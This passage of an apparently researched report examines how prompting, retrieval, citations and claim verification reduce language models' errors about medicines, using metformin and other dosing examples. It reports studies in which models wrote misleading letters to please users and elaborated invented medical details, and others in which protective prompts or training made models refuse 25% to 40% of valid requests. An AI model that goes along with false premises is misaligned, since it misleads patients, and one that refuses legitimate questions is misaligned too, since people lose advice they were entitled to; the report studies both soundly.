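Combining retrieved examples with self-criticism significantly improved accuracy for three of the five open models tested, and it worked better than chain-of-thought. Adding retrieved examples without the self-criticism gave little benefit. The last step is meant to prevent a revision from making a correct answer wrong, but it relies on the same model's judgement.

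The answers were all in the discharge summaries, so the study measures how well a model reads a document rather than how well it remembers drug facts. GPT-4o graded the models' responses. Three medical students checked a sample of 100 and agreed with each other only modestly (kappa of 0.287, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The five models were also small, so the result may not hold for leading commercial ones.

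### Do gaps in knowledge matter less than reasoning?

Physicians who audited the remaining errors in the 11-model study attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge. The researchers conclude that safety comes from strong reasoning and broad knowledge rather than narrow medical training. If gaps in knowledge mattered little, better prompts could remove most errors about drugs.

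The audit only weakly supports that reading. It appears to rest on 20 published case reports, which the researchers gave to the models, asking them to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. Most of the facts were therefore in the prompt, and a task about the order of events will naturally produce errors about time. None of the three tasks required a model to recall a dose or a contraindication.

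The physicians also often disagreed about the type of hallucination. Their agreement was 0.272 on an index that runs from 0 (no overlap between their labels) to 1 (identical labels). Many errors may not have a single cause. When GPT-4o classified the 348 wrong answers in *Med-HEAL*, it labelled 98.0% as factual errors and 82.2% as incomplete reasoning, so most answers had both labels. If a study assigns each error to only one category, the share in each category can vary widely depending on how the study treats errors that fit more than one.

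The proportions differ in other tests. In the 15-model test, medical factual errors affected 29% of answers from commercial models and 49% from open ones, while faulty logic affected 22% to 26%. Factual errors caused only a small share of the failures in the NHS medication reviews, where the system had a patient's record to work from. The importance of missing knowledge seems to depend on the task. Faulty reasoning causes most of the errors when a model has to interpret a long record, but answering a patient's question about a rare contraindication depends mainly on whether the model has learned it.

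Errors in reasoning about time are a particular concern in pharmacovigilance because a drug can't have caused a symptom that began before the patient took it. HLTH (2026), a health-industry website, describes a case in which a woman's cough started before her first dose of enalapril, a blood-pressure drug that often causes a dry cough. The models still named enalapril as the cause, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so after stating that the cough came first. Some models made this error even when the prompt asked for a timeline and the strongest opposing argument. This is only one case, but it shows that a model can write a correct step and then give an answer that contradicts it.

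### Requests built on a false premise

Some of the largest improvements from prompting occur when the user states something false. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) chose 50 drugs, from very common to rare, each with one brand name and one generic name. They asked five models to write a persuasive letter saying the brand-name drug had new side effects and people should take the generic instead. The letter makes no sense because both names refer to the same drug. Earlier tests showed that the models could match the names almost perfectly, so a model that wrote the letter was going along with the user, not failing to match the names.

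The researchers then tried two additions to the prompt. One told the models they could refuse, and the other told them to recall how the brand and generic names were related before answering. The table shows how many of the 50 requests each model refused.

| Model | Plain request | With both additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 | 46 |
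| Llama 3 8B | 3 | At least 33 |

Permission to refuse, on its own, raised refusals to 32 for GPT-4 and 31 for GPT-4o, but barely changed how the Llama models behaved. With both additions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o explained the mistake in all 47 of their refusals. Llama 3 8B refused 33 requests without giving the correct reason. Such a refusal prevents a false letter but leaves the user believing that the two names refer to different drugs.

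With only 50 drugs, a result of 47 is compatible with a true rate of about 84% to 98%. The recall instruction also gave the models a strong hint about where the mistake was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this approach does not scale, because a developer would need to predict which fact exposes each false request.

A user's prompt may also include a detail that doesn't exist. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, models often repeated the made-up detail and confidently explained it, but a one-line warning in the prompt made this much rarer.

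The same group repeated the experiment with GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A single protective prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%.

This is a large effect for one added instruction, but 77 failures in 1,000 would still be too many for a system that processes safety reports without human review. The comparison with GPT-4o also shows that a newer model isn't necessarily better at rejecting false information. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, argues in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that medical AI needs built-in safeguards to check claims before it presents them as fact.

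Neither experiment included GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026, so the percentages are better evidence that a protective prompt can work than they are of how often current models fail.

### Missing facts, needless refusals and new models

Prompting works best when the model has learned the relevant fact but fails to use it, as in the brand-name experiment. Rewording a prompt can't supply a fact that the weights don't contain. If a regulator changed a label after the model's knowledge cutoff, chain-of-thought will produce reasoning based on the old label, and chain-of-verification will confirm the outdated answer. At best, the output will include a warning that the information may be out of date.

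A protective prompt can also make a model refuse reasonable requests. Every request in the brand-name experiment was illogical, so a model that refused everything would have scored 50 out of 50. Every case in the Mount Sinai experiment contained an invented detail. Neither experiment shows how its prompt affects answers to ordinary questions.

Chen and colleagues tested valid requests, such as letters about genuine FDA recalls, only on two models that they had trained further to refuse illogical requests. One complied with 15 of 20 valid requests and the other with 12. The researchers consider this a good balance because the models explained their refusals, but the models still refused 25% and 40% of valid requests. A prompt might cause more or fewer needless refusals than this training did.

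Even a low rate of needless refusals produces many of them, because most questions don't contain a false premise. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions about drugs contain one, and a new prompt raises the number the model detects from 20 to 47. If the prompt also makes the model refuse 5% of the other 950 questions, it prevents 27 bad answers but causes about 48 needless refusals. This may be worthwhile if the bad answers involve digoxin and the refusals involve hay fever tablets. It may not be if the refused questions are urgent, since giving no advice can also cause severe harm.

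A prompt that works with one model may fail with another. Permission to refuse helped GPT-4 but not Llama, and self-criticism helped three models out of five. A hospital that uses a commercial chatbot may not know when the company changes the underlying model, so it needs to repeat its tests regularly, with both false and valid requests. The tests also have to be fairly large. If a model makes no errors on n independent test questions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A perfect result on 50 questions is compatible with an error rate of about 6%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 questions without an error.

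## What does supplying the right document fix, and what does it leave?

A document can give a model facts that its weights lack, which rewording the prompt cannot do. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates this by searching a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and giving them to the model along with the question.

RAG is a natural fit for choosing doses for patients with impaired kidneys, because these doses depend on exact limits that few people remember. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* notes that adverse drug reactions often result from overdosing, frequently because of impaired kidneys. For example, a doctor might ask a RAG system whether a man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 40 can start metformin, and at what dose. The current US label advises against starting the drug at an eGFR between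 30 and 45, so a correct answer gives that advice and no starting dose.

### From label to answer

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the most common set-up, in which a program splits the source texts into passages, turns each passage into a list of numbers and retrieves the passages that best match the question. Each step can lead to a false answer, even when the correct label is in the collection.

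Splitting is necessary because labels are long. Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *FDARxBench*, built a test from 700 US drug labels, which had an average of about 7,700 tokens and 46 passages each. The simplest method cuts the text at a fixed length, but *RegGuard* (2026), which describes an assistant for pharmaceutical regulation, warns that this often breaks clauses apart or merges unrelated text. Tables are especially vulnerable. Suppose a hospital guide sets out metformin's limits like this:

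| eGFR | Starting metformin | Continuing metformin |
|---|---|---|
| 45 or above | Usual dose | Usual dose |
| 30 to 44 | Not recommended | Weigh benefits against risks |
| Below 30 | Contraindicated | Contraindicated |

If the cut falls below the first row, the next passage begins with "30 to 44", followed by two pieces of advice without headings. The model may then tell the doctor to weigh benefits against risks, which is the advice for patients who already take the drug. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation for Health Documents* (2025) reports this problem with large tables. The study excluded questions about tables from its usability test, so its results don't show how the system handles them. Cutting at section headings and repeating a table's headings in every passage avoids much of the problem.

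An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. It gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The program converts the question in the same way and ranks the passages by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + … + q_d p_d) / (√(q₁² + … + q_d²) × √(p₁² + … + p_d²))

Here q is the question's vector, p is the passage's vector and d is the number of values in each. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In an invented example with two values per vector instead of hundreds, a question about ordinary metformin tablets is (3, 4), a passage on those tablets is (4, 3) and a passage on extended-release tablets is (5, 12). The similarities are 24/25 = 0.96 and 63/65 = 0.97, so the passage on the wrong formulation ranks first. The two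 texts are nearly identical, but extended-release metformin usually starts at 500 mg once a day instead of twice.

Searching by exact words is an older method. The standard formula, BM25, gives a passage a higher score the more of the question's words it contains, adjusts for the passage's length and counts rare words more. A word that appears in n of N passages has a weight of

ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5))

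BM25 gives more weight to rarer words. In a collection of 10,000 passages, a drug name that appears in ten has a weight of 6.9, while a word that appears in half has a weight of 0.7. This makes BM25 good at finding the right drug, but it can miss a passage on "renal impairment" if the user writes "weak kidneys".

Many systems combine the two scores. Xiong and colleagues compared the methods on factual questions about drug labels. The table shows the average share of the needed passages each method found.

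| Method | In the top result | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (exact words) | 55.8% | 79.7% |
| MiniLM (vectors) | 42.3% | 75.0% |
| ReContriever (vectors) | 22.0% | 58.9% |
| BM25 and MiniLM, equal weights | 58.0% | 80.8% |

Drug labels use standard phrases, which probably explains why searching for exact words worked better than comparing vectors. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read summaries of every section and choose the relevant ones. This outperformed both BM25 and vector search, but they tested it on only four clinical guidelines. It would cost much more to run on a national collection of labels.

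None of these scores accounts for a document's date. Metformin's pre-2016 label also discusses kidney function, so it may match the question as well as the current label. A system can avoid retrieving the old label by storing the drug, formulation and date with each passage and removing unsuitable passages before ranking the rest.

After the search, re-ranking reorders the best results with a slower, more careful method, often a second model that reads the question and each passage together. It can't recover a passage that the search missed. Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026), in *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, adapted the ranking to medicines. Their system searches 8,759 segments from 1,343 articles on drugs and the liver, and prioritizes the drug in question and the most relevant sections.

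Finally, the model reads the best passages and writes an answer with citations. Those passages may be relevant but insufficient. For example, the contraindications section of the metformin label rules the drug out below an eGFR of 30. If the system retrieves only that section, the model may conclude that a man with an eGFR of 40 can start the drug, because the advice against starting it is in another section. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose but had not examined its safety.

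The model may also override a passage that does contain the answer. Pham and Vo (2024), in *Towards Reliable Medical Question Answering*, explain that models can favour their parametric knowledge over the text in the prompt. A model that has learned metformin's old creatinine limit may apply it while citing the current label, which makes the error hard to notice.

*FDARxBench* separates failures of search from failures of reading. Xiong and colleagues asked ten models the same questions with no label, with the whole label and with only the passages that contained the answer. Averaged over the ten models, the accuracies were:

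| What the model received | Questions about one section | Questions that combine two sections |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 22% | 34% |
| The whole label | 53% | 40% |
| Only the right passages | 79% | 74% |

Supplying the right passages more than tripled accuracy on the simpler questions, but about a fifth of the answers were still wrong. Some of these may reflect flaws in the test, since one language model wrote the questions and another graded the answers. Supplying too much text also caused errors. On questions that combine two sections of a drug label, GPT-5.1 scored 51.5% with no label, 46.1% with the whole label and 80.5% with the right passages.

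### Looking up the answer instead

A database can avoid several of these failures. It stores each fact in a separate field, so a program can request the rule for a drug, a formulation and a level of kidney function. The language model turns the doctor's question into a request such as "metformin, ordinary tablet, new patient, eGFR 40", and the database returns "starting not recommended". The model then only has to explain the result. Developers call this tool use, because the model uses another program for part of the work.

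A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a "treats" link from metformin to type 2 diabetes. The system in *Federated Knowledge Retrieval Elevates Large Language Model Performance on Biomedical Benchmarks* identifies the drugs, genes or diseases in a question, looks them up in a graph and adds the resulting links to the prompt. Graphs are useful for questions that require several steps, such as which of a patient's drugs affect the same enzyme.

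Exact lookup works better than text search when a question has one correct value and the user has supplied everything needed to find it. Examples include dose limits, available strengths and listed interactions. If the value is missing, the database can return nothing, whereas a text search usually returns the closest passage it has. An answer based on an empty result needs careful wording, because two drugs may interact even though nobody has entered the interaction. Text search works better when the answer is an explanation, or when a symptom could have many names.

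Lookup also depends on identifying the right drug. *DrugRAG* (Kazemzadeh, Mokhtari Dizaji and colleagues, 2025) found that several models repeatedly confused the allergy medicines Tavist (clemastine) and Tavist ND (loratadine). After such a mix-up, a database would return accurate facts about the wrong drug. RxNorm, a US catalogue of drug names, can match brands to ingredients but contains no treatment advice.

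No single source covers everything. Kazemzadeh and colleagues considered several but decided against querying them directly. The FDA's openFDA service provides labels and reports of harm, but these need a lot of processing. DrugBank requires a licence and mainly serves researchers. Professional references such as UpToDate and Lexicomp would suit the task but restrict automated access.

Supplying the right document does not fix calculation errors, which need a different tool. In *User Beware* (2026), Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked six chatbots for antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys. For a 10 kg child, Claude recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day and converted this to 13 to 17 mg per kg per hour, when the correct figure is 1.3 to 1.7. A calculator would have prevented this tenfold error, but it would not have corrected the daily dose, which was less than half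 of what the literature supports.

A calculator can also give the right answer to the wrong sum. Doctors often estimate kidney function with the Cockcroft–Gault formula:

creatinine clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for women

Another case was a 25-year-old woman who weighed 60 kg and had a creatinine of 3.0 mg/dL. The formula gives a creatinine clearance of about 27 mL/min. But her creatinine had doubled in a day and she had produced no urine for 24 hours, so her kidneys were probably filtering almost nothing. The formula is only valid when creatinine is stable, and a dose based on 27 mL/min could be too high. The system needs a rule for when not to use the calculator.

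### DrugGPT and DrugRAG

DrugGPT is one of the best-known systems for questions about medicines. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A collaborative large language model for drug analysis*, built it from three cooperating language models:

1. An inquiry model picks out the diseases, symptoms and drugs in the question and decides what knowledge the answer needs.
2. A knowledge model finds that information in a graph of diseases, symptoms and drugs, which draws on Drugs.com, the UK's National Health Service and the research database PubMed.
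3. An evidence model writes the answer using only the retrieved knowledge, and cites the sources.

DrugGPT's developers kept the models' weights frozen but trained a soft prompt, a set of numbers that the program places in front of the user's text. DrugGPT therefore just about meets this report's definition of a method without retraining, although most hospitals couldn't train a soft prompt for a commercial chatbot.

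DrugGPT outperformed every model it was compared with, but by very different margins:

| Test | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | DrugGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing questions | 83.5% | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| Effects of drugs with alcohol and in pregnancy | 46.5% | 52.0% | 91.8% |
| Whether two drugs interact | 62.8% | 68.1% | 97.1% |

The knowledge model contributed the most, raising accuracy on the licensing questions from 55.8% to 82.7%. However, the result on interactions is less impressive than it looks. The test contains 500 pairs of drugs that interact and 500 that don't, and the researchers verified the second group using Drugs.com, where DrugGPT also looks up answers.

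The same problem affects a test on interactions with Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, because all the answers came from Drugs.com. DrugGPT scored 93.5% and GPT-4 scored 56.5%. These tests show that DrugGPT can find and use facts in its collection, which is valuable, but they don't show that the facts are right. On questions from an independent exam, DrugGPT led Claude 3 Opus by only 1.4 percentage points. All the models compared are now old.

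DrugRAG is simpler and leaves the answering model unchanged. OpenAI's o3 reduces a question to three to six key terms, a commercial service called Medical Chat returns up to 200 words of drug information, and the model under test answers with that text in its prompt. Kazemzadeh and colleagues tried it on 141 multiple-choice pharmacy questions and counted how many answers the system corrected and how many it changed from right to wrong.

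| Model | Without DrugRAG | With DrugRAG | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 67% | 42 | 10 |
| Bio-Medical Llama 3 8B | 46% | 59% | 30 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 71% | 22 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 79% | 35 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 84% | 28 | 15 |

The last column shows that some correct answers became wrong after the model was given the right document, which can't be seen from the average. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, 25 of the 60 answers that changed became wrong. The improvements for both Gemini models were also small enough to be due to chance.

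It is unclear how much of the gain came from the documents. On its own, o3 answered 89% of the questions correctly, so its choice of key terms may have pointed weaker models towards the answer. Medical Chat also uses a language model to write its summaries. Giving the models o3's terms without drug information would have separated the effect of the terms from that of the information. The researchers did not try DrugRAG on the strongest models, including GPT-5, which scored 92% without it.

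### When retrieval makes answers worse

*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2024) was the first systematic comparison of medical RAG systems. The most detailed evaluation since then is by Kim and colleagues, who tested a typical RAG system on 100 patients' questions and 100 exam-style cases. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgements about the retrieved passages, citations and answers.

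Only 21.8% of the top 16 retrieved passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 were. A question about whether poison ivy is contagious retrieved passages on the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama 3.1 8B used them in its answer. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were entirely factual fell from 68% to 62%.

Missing passages also made models omit essential points. When the search missed the evidence for such a point, Llama 3.1 8B included that point 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it answered without documents. The model could evidently produce some of these facts without documents but omitted them because the passages didn't mention them. In an answer about a medicine, the omitted fact could be a contraindication.

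The researchers then had a model reason about the question to write a better search, and trained a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval.

| Model and test | Typical RAG | Improved RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical questions | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, difficult published cases | −0.3 | +5.0 |
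| GPT-5.4, medical questions | −2.6 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, difficult published cases | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The improved system outperformed the typical one for all nine models tested, but it didn't help the two strongest. The new search could also mislead the model. In one case, the model's first guess was the wrong infection, so it searched for evidence about that infection and never found the right one.

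A simple calculation explains why the same documents can help one model and harm another. Let a be a model's accuracy without documents, g its accuracy with the right passage, b its accuracy with the wrong ones, and r the share of questions for which the search finds the right passage. Retrieval then changes accuracy by

r × g + (1 − r) × b − a

It helps only if r is greater than (a − b)/(g − b). With invented figures:

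| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without documents (a) | 50% | 92% |
| With the right passage (g) | 90% | 96% |
| With the wrong passages (b) | 40% | 85% |
| Change if the search succeeds 60% of the time | +20 points | −0.4 points |
| Success rate needed to break even | 20% | 64% |

A good passage can improve a stronger model's answers only a little, and a bad one can harm them more. This explains much of the disagreement between studies. Retrieval helps most when the model lacks the fact, the collection contains it and the search finds it without too much irrelevant text. DrugGPT's interaction tests met these conditions almost perfectly. Retrieval helps strong models less with medical exams and published cases because they have already learned much of that material.

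Questions about drug labels are closer to the favourable case for retrieval, since models answered only 22% of the simpler ones correctly from memory. Label changes made after a model's knowledge cutoff are an even better case, but Kim and colleagues note that benchmarks such as theirs rarely include information from after the cutoff. They recommend comparing every RAG system with the same model without retrieval, and repeating the comparison whenever the model, the search method or the document collection changes.

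Specialised doses are another favourable case, and Hambrick and colleagues provide some evidence. Between July and September 2025, six investigators gave three cases to the free versions of six chatbots and compared the answers with doses they had agreed on in advance from the literature. Each investigator also put the cases to one chatbot three times to see how much its recommended daily dose varied.

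| Chatbot | Agreement with the literature | Answers that cited sources | Average variation in daily dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 18 of 18 | 50% |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 15 of 18 | 263% |
| Copilot | 69.3% | 14 of 18 | 126% |
| Claude | 69.3% | 6 of 18 | 108% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 14 of 18 | 469% |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 6 of 18 | 248% |

OpenEvidence, which is designed for doctors and uses medical literature, did best by a wide margin. This fits the NOHARM results described earlier, in which clinical tools that search medical sources had the lowest rates of severe error. But three cases are too few to rank the products reliably, and the chatbots differ in many ways besides retrieval. Perplexity's sources were all real and suited to the patient's age and condition, yet the doses it gave often disagreed with the literature and varied widely between attempts.

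### Does a citation show that a claim is supported?

Wu and Liu, in *From Hallucinations to Evidence*, argue that retrieval makes hallucinations easier to detect, because a claim that the retrieved text doesn't support is more likely to stand out. They helped develop DrugGPT, so they have a stake in the method. Their argument assumes that somebody compares the claim with the text, but a busy reader may see a citation and take the claim as proven.

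*When fluency outpaces provenance* suggests asking whether a source exists, supports the specific claim and is adequate for the user's purpose. Retrieval makes invented sources less common but doesn't eliminate them. In the evaluation by Kim and colleagues, 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's did not come from the retrieved passages. The researchers checked some of these and could not confirm the existence of 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's.

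Models often cite real sources that do not support their claims. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. About 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support even when it could search the web.

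A stricter design requires the model to copy an exact quotation for every claim, so readers don't have to search a long document. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models this way on 222 questions about heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the source, allowing for small formatting differences, and a language model judged whether the quotation supported the whole claim. The last column shows the result after the researchers searched the same source sections for better quotations.

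| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by it | Fully supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In most of the larger models' failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim. For example, a model might write that metformin is contraindicated below an eGFR of 30 and that patients between 30 and 45 should not start it, but quote only the sentence about 30. The claim is true and the quotation is real, but the reader can't verify the part that matters for a patient with an eGFR of 40. The last column shows that the sources often contained the missing support, so Claude Opus 5's low scores reflect poorly chosen quotations more than false claims.

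An unsupported claim can still be true. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o's statements were factual 95.2% of the time when the passage it cited was irrelevant, compared with 97.1% when the passage was relevant. The gap was larger for Llama 3.1 8B, at 85.3% compared with 94.0%.

Longer searches can make citations less reliable. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) examined research reports that 14 models had written on general topics. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the cited claims. When the researchers raised the limit on two models' search tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4.

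These percentages aren't directly comparable with those for quotations. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, so one link often had to support several claims, and they counted uncertain cases as failures. Zhang and colleagues applied each citation only to the nearest claim.

A claim can also be fully supported by an unsuitable source, such as metformin's pre-2016 label. To catch that error, the system would have to compare the label's date with the current version's.

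## Can a second pass find and correct false statements?

A system can also check an answer after the model has written it. In claim verification, the system splits the answer into single statements, compares each with a source, and corrects or removes those that fail. Tests such as DAHL split answers the same way to score a model, but a verification system uses the results to revise the answer before a patient or doctor reads it.

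### From answer to verdict

Suppose a patient with an eGFR of 25 asks about metformin, and a model replies: "The label rules out metformin only below an eGFR of 20, so you can take it. The maximum dose is 2,550 mg a day. Most people find it easiest to remember at breakfast." A typical system then takes four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. A search retrieves passages for each claim, using the same methods as RAG.
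3. A verifier, usually another language model, labels each claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
4. The system keeps the supported claims and revises or deletes the others. It may then check the revised answer again.

| Claim | What the label says | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit is an eGFR of 20 | The limit is 30 | Contradicted | Change to 30 |
| This patient can take metformin | Contraindicated at 25 | Contradicted | Advise against it |
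| The maximum is 2,550 mg a day | The same | Supported | Keep |
| It is easiest to remember at breakfast | Nothing | Unverifiable | Delete or mark as unsupported |

The claim about this patient matters most, but it is harder to check because the verifier needs both the label and the kidney result. A system that checks only general statements could correct the limit to 30 and leave in the advice to take the tablets.

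Some verifiers use other labels. The one in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) adds "ambiguous" for passages that disagree, which would be useful if a search returned both the current metformin label and the pre-2016 one. The model that judged quotations for Zhang and colleagues had to mark a claim as contradicted if the source contradicted any point in it, and to distinguish claims that overstate the source from claims that add to it. For example, "nobody with an eGFR below 45 may take metformin" overstates the drug's label, which advises against starting metformin at that level.

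### What a verifier removes and what it leaves

In an invented example, a set of answers contains 100 claims, 20 of them false. A verifier rejects 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones, and the system deletes every rejected claim. This removes 16 false claims and 8 true ones, leaving 4 false claims among the remaining 76. If the verifier rejects only 40% of the false claims, 12 false claims remain among 84.

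| | No check | Catches 80% | Catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims deleted | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| True claims deleted | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| False claims left | 20 of 100 | 4 of 76 | 12 of 84 |
| Share of remaining claims that are false | 20% | 5.3% | 14.3% |

A verifier is likely to miss many false statements when it shares the writer's errors, as it does when one model does both jobs from memory. Different models can share errors too, because they learn from similar text. For example, two models may both have failed to learn a contraindication, a kind of fact that Rayeed and colleagues found is often left out of general prose. Giving the verifier a drug label reduces this problem, provided the search finds the right passage and the verifier follows it.

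In general, if a share f of the claims is false, and the verifier rejects a share c of the false claims and a share w of the true ones, the share of false claims left is

f(1 − c) / (f(1 − c) + (1 − f)(1 − w))

The same verifier, which catches 80% of false claims, is less useful when errors are rare. If only 2 of 100 claims are false, it deletes 1.6 false claims and 9.8 true ones on average. This lowers the share of false claims from 2% to about 0.5%, but it removes about six true claims for every false one, and some of those true claims may be warnings.

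### An early system for pharmacovigilance

Muneeswaran, Sai Prakash and colleagues (2023), in *Minimizing Factual Inconsistency and Hallucination in Large Language Models*, described one of the earlier verification systems for questions about drug safety. Their Factual Evidence framework checks the model's reasons before it writes the answer:

1. The **retriever** searches documents, knowledge graphs and the web, and gives each passage an identifier.
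2. The **rationale generator** explains what each passage contributes to the question.
3. The **verifier** gives each explanation one of six labels. Three are for correct explanations: stated in the passage, implied by it, or additional information. The other three are for false, off-topic and illogical explanations.
4. The **refiner** rewrites the incorrect explanations, using the verifier's reasons as feedback.
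5. The **answer generator** writes the answer from the explanations alone and cites the passages behind them.

The researchers tested the framework with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 200 questions about the adverse effects of 40 drugs. They also removed parts of the framework to see how much each contributed.

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 65.21% |
| Ordinary RAG | 75.19% |
| Explanations and answer written in one step | 88.43% |
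| Separate steps, without the verifier and refiner | 93.78% |
| Full framework | 96.85% |

The full framework improved on ordinary RAG by 21.66 percentage points, but 18.59 of those came before the verifier and refiner were added. Most of the benefit therefore came from making the model explain each passage before answering, which is a form of chain-of-thought. The verifier and refiner added 3.07 points, or about six questions out of 200, which could be due to chance.

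The figures are also uncertain. GPT-4 graded the answers, and outsiders cannot repeat the test because the questions are private. None of the percentages in the table corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 200, though they could be averages over several runs. The main table lists an accuracy of 75.19% for ordinary RAG, but the table on removing components lists 65.21%, which is the main table's figure for no retrieval. This looks like a copying error. On PubMedQA, a public set of research questions, the framework raised accuracy from 72.67% to 88.49%.

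One of the paper's examples shows how the verifier can go wrong. Asked how eflornithine affects hair growth, the model reasoned that because finasteride, a different drug, increases hair growth, eflornithine might reduce it. The verifier rightly flagged this as illogical, although the conclusion is true, since doctors prescribe eflornithine cream to slow the growth of facial hair. After the refiner rewrote the explanation, the verifier passed it with a muddled justification, labelling the point as implied by the passage and then describing it as explicitly stated there, although the passage was about finasteride.

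### Checking the verifier

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested whether a verifier's verdicts are correct, which many studies assume. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, and a cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked the claims against four European heart guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the rejected claims in up to three rounds. The study repeated this three times with each of four search methods, producing 1,920 answers. The researchers examined all 606 claims that the verifier rejected on its first pass, and a doctor confirmed which were real errors.

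| What the rejected claim turned out to be | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A real error | 284 | 47% |
| Consistent with the guidelines | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| Based on a different version of a guideline | 37 | 6% |

A study that counted every rejected claim as a hallucination would therefore have reported about twice as many hallucinations as there were. For medicines, claims from superseded guidelines may also deserve to count as errors, but even then only about half of the rejections would be justified.

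The verifier also missed most errors. The 284 cases came from 59 distinct errors, and a single run caught 36% to 41% of these. Combining the rejections from three runs raised this to between 71% and 80%, but also combined their false alarms. These figures overstate the catch rate, because the 59 include only errors that at least one run caught. To look for errors that every run missed, the doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. The results suggest that about 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or roughly 450 of 14,274. Adding these to the 284 gives a catch rate of about 39%, close to the worse case in the invented example. The sample was small, so the true catch rate could be from about 23% to 75%.

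Most of the errors were near misses. In 42% of the 59, a number was wrong, such as a threshold or a dose. Two of the accepted answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Masimov and colleagues estimate that a simple program comparing numbers and the strength of recommendations would have caught four of the five errors the doctor found.

Rewriting fixed most errors but introduced new ones. The system corrected 38 of the 59 errors and weakened another 8 into more defensible claims. But of 75 correct claims that the verifier had wrongly rejected, rewriting made 15 false. In the invented example, rewriting the 24 rejected claims at these rates would keep all 100 claims, about 9 of them false, while deleting them would leave 76 claims, 4 of them false.

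The paper reports that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error. However, that figure counts only errors the verifier still rejected at the end, not those it had accepted, so the real share is probably much higher. The system also did not check claims about individual patients, which it treated as unverifiable. In the metformin example, it might have corrected the limit but left "you can take it" in place.

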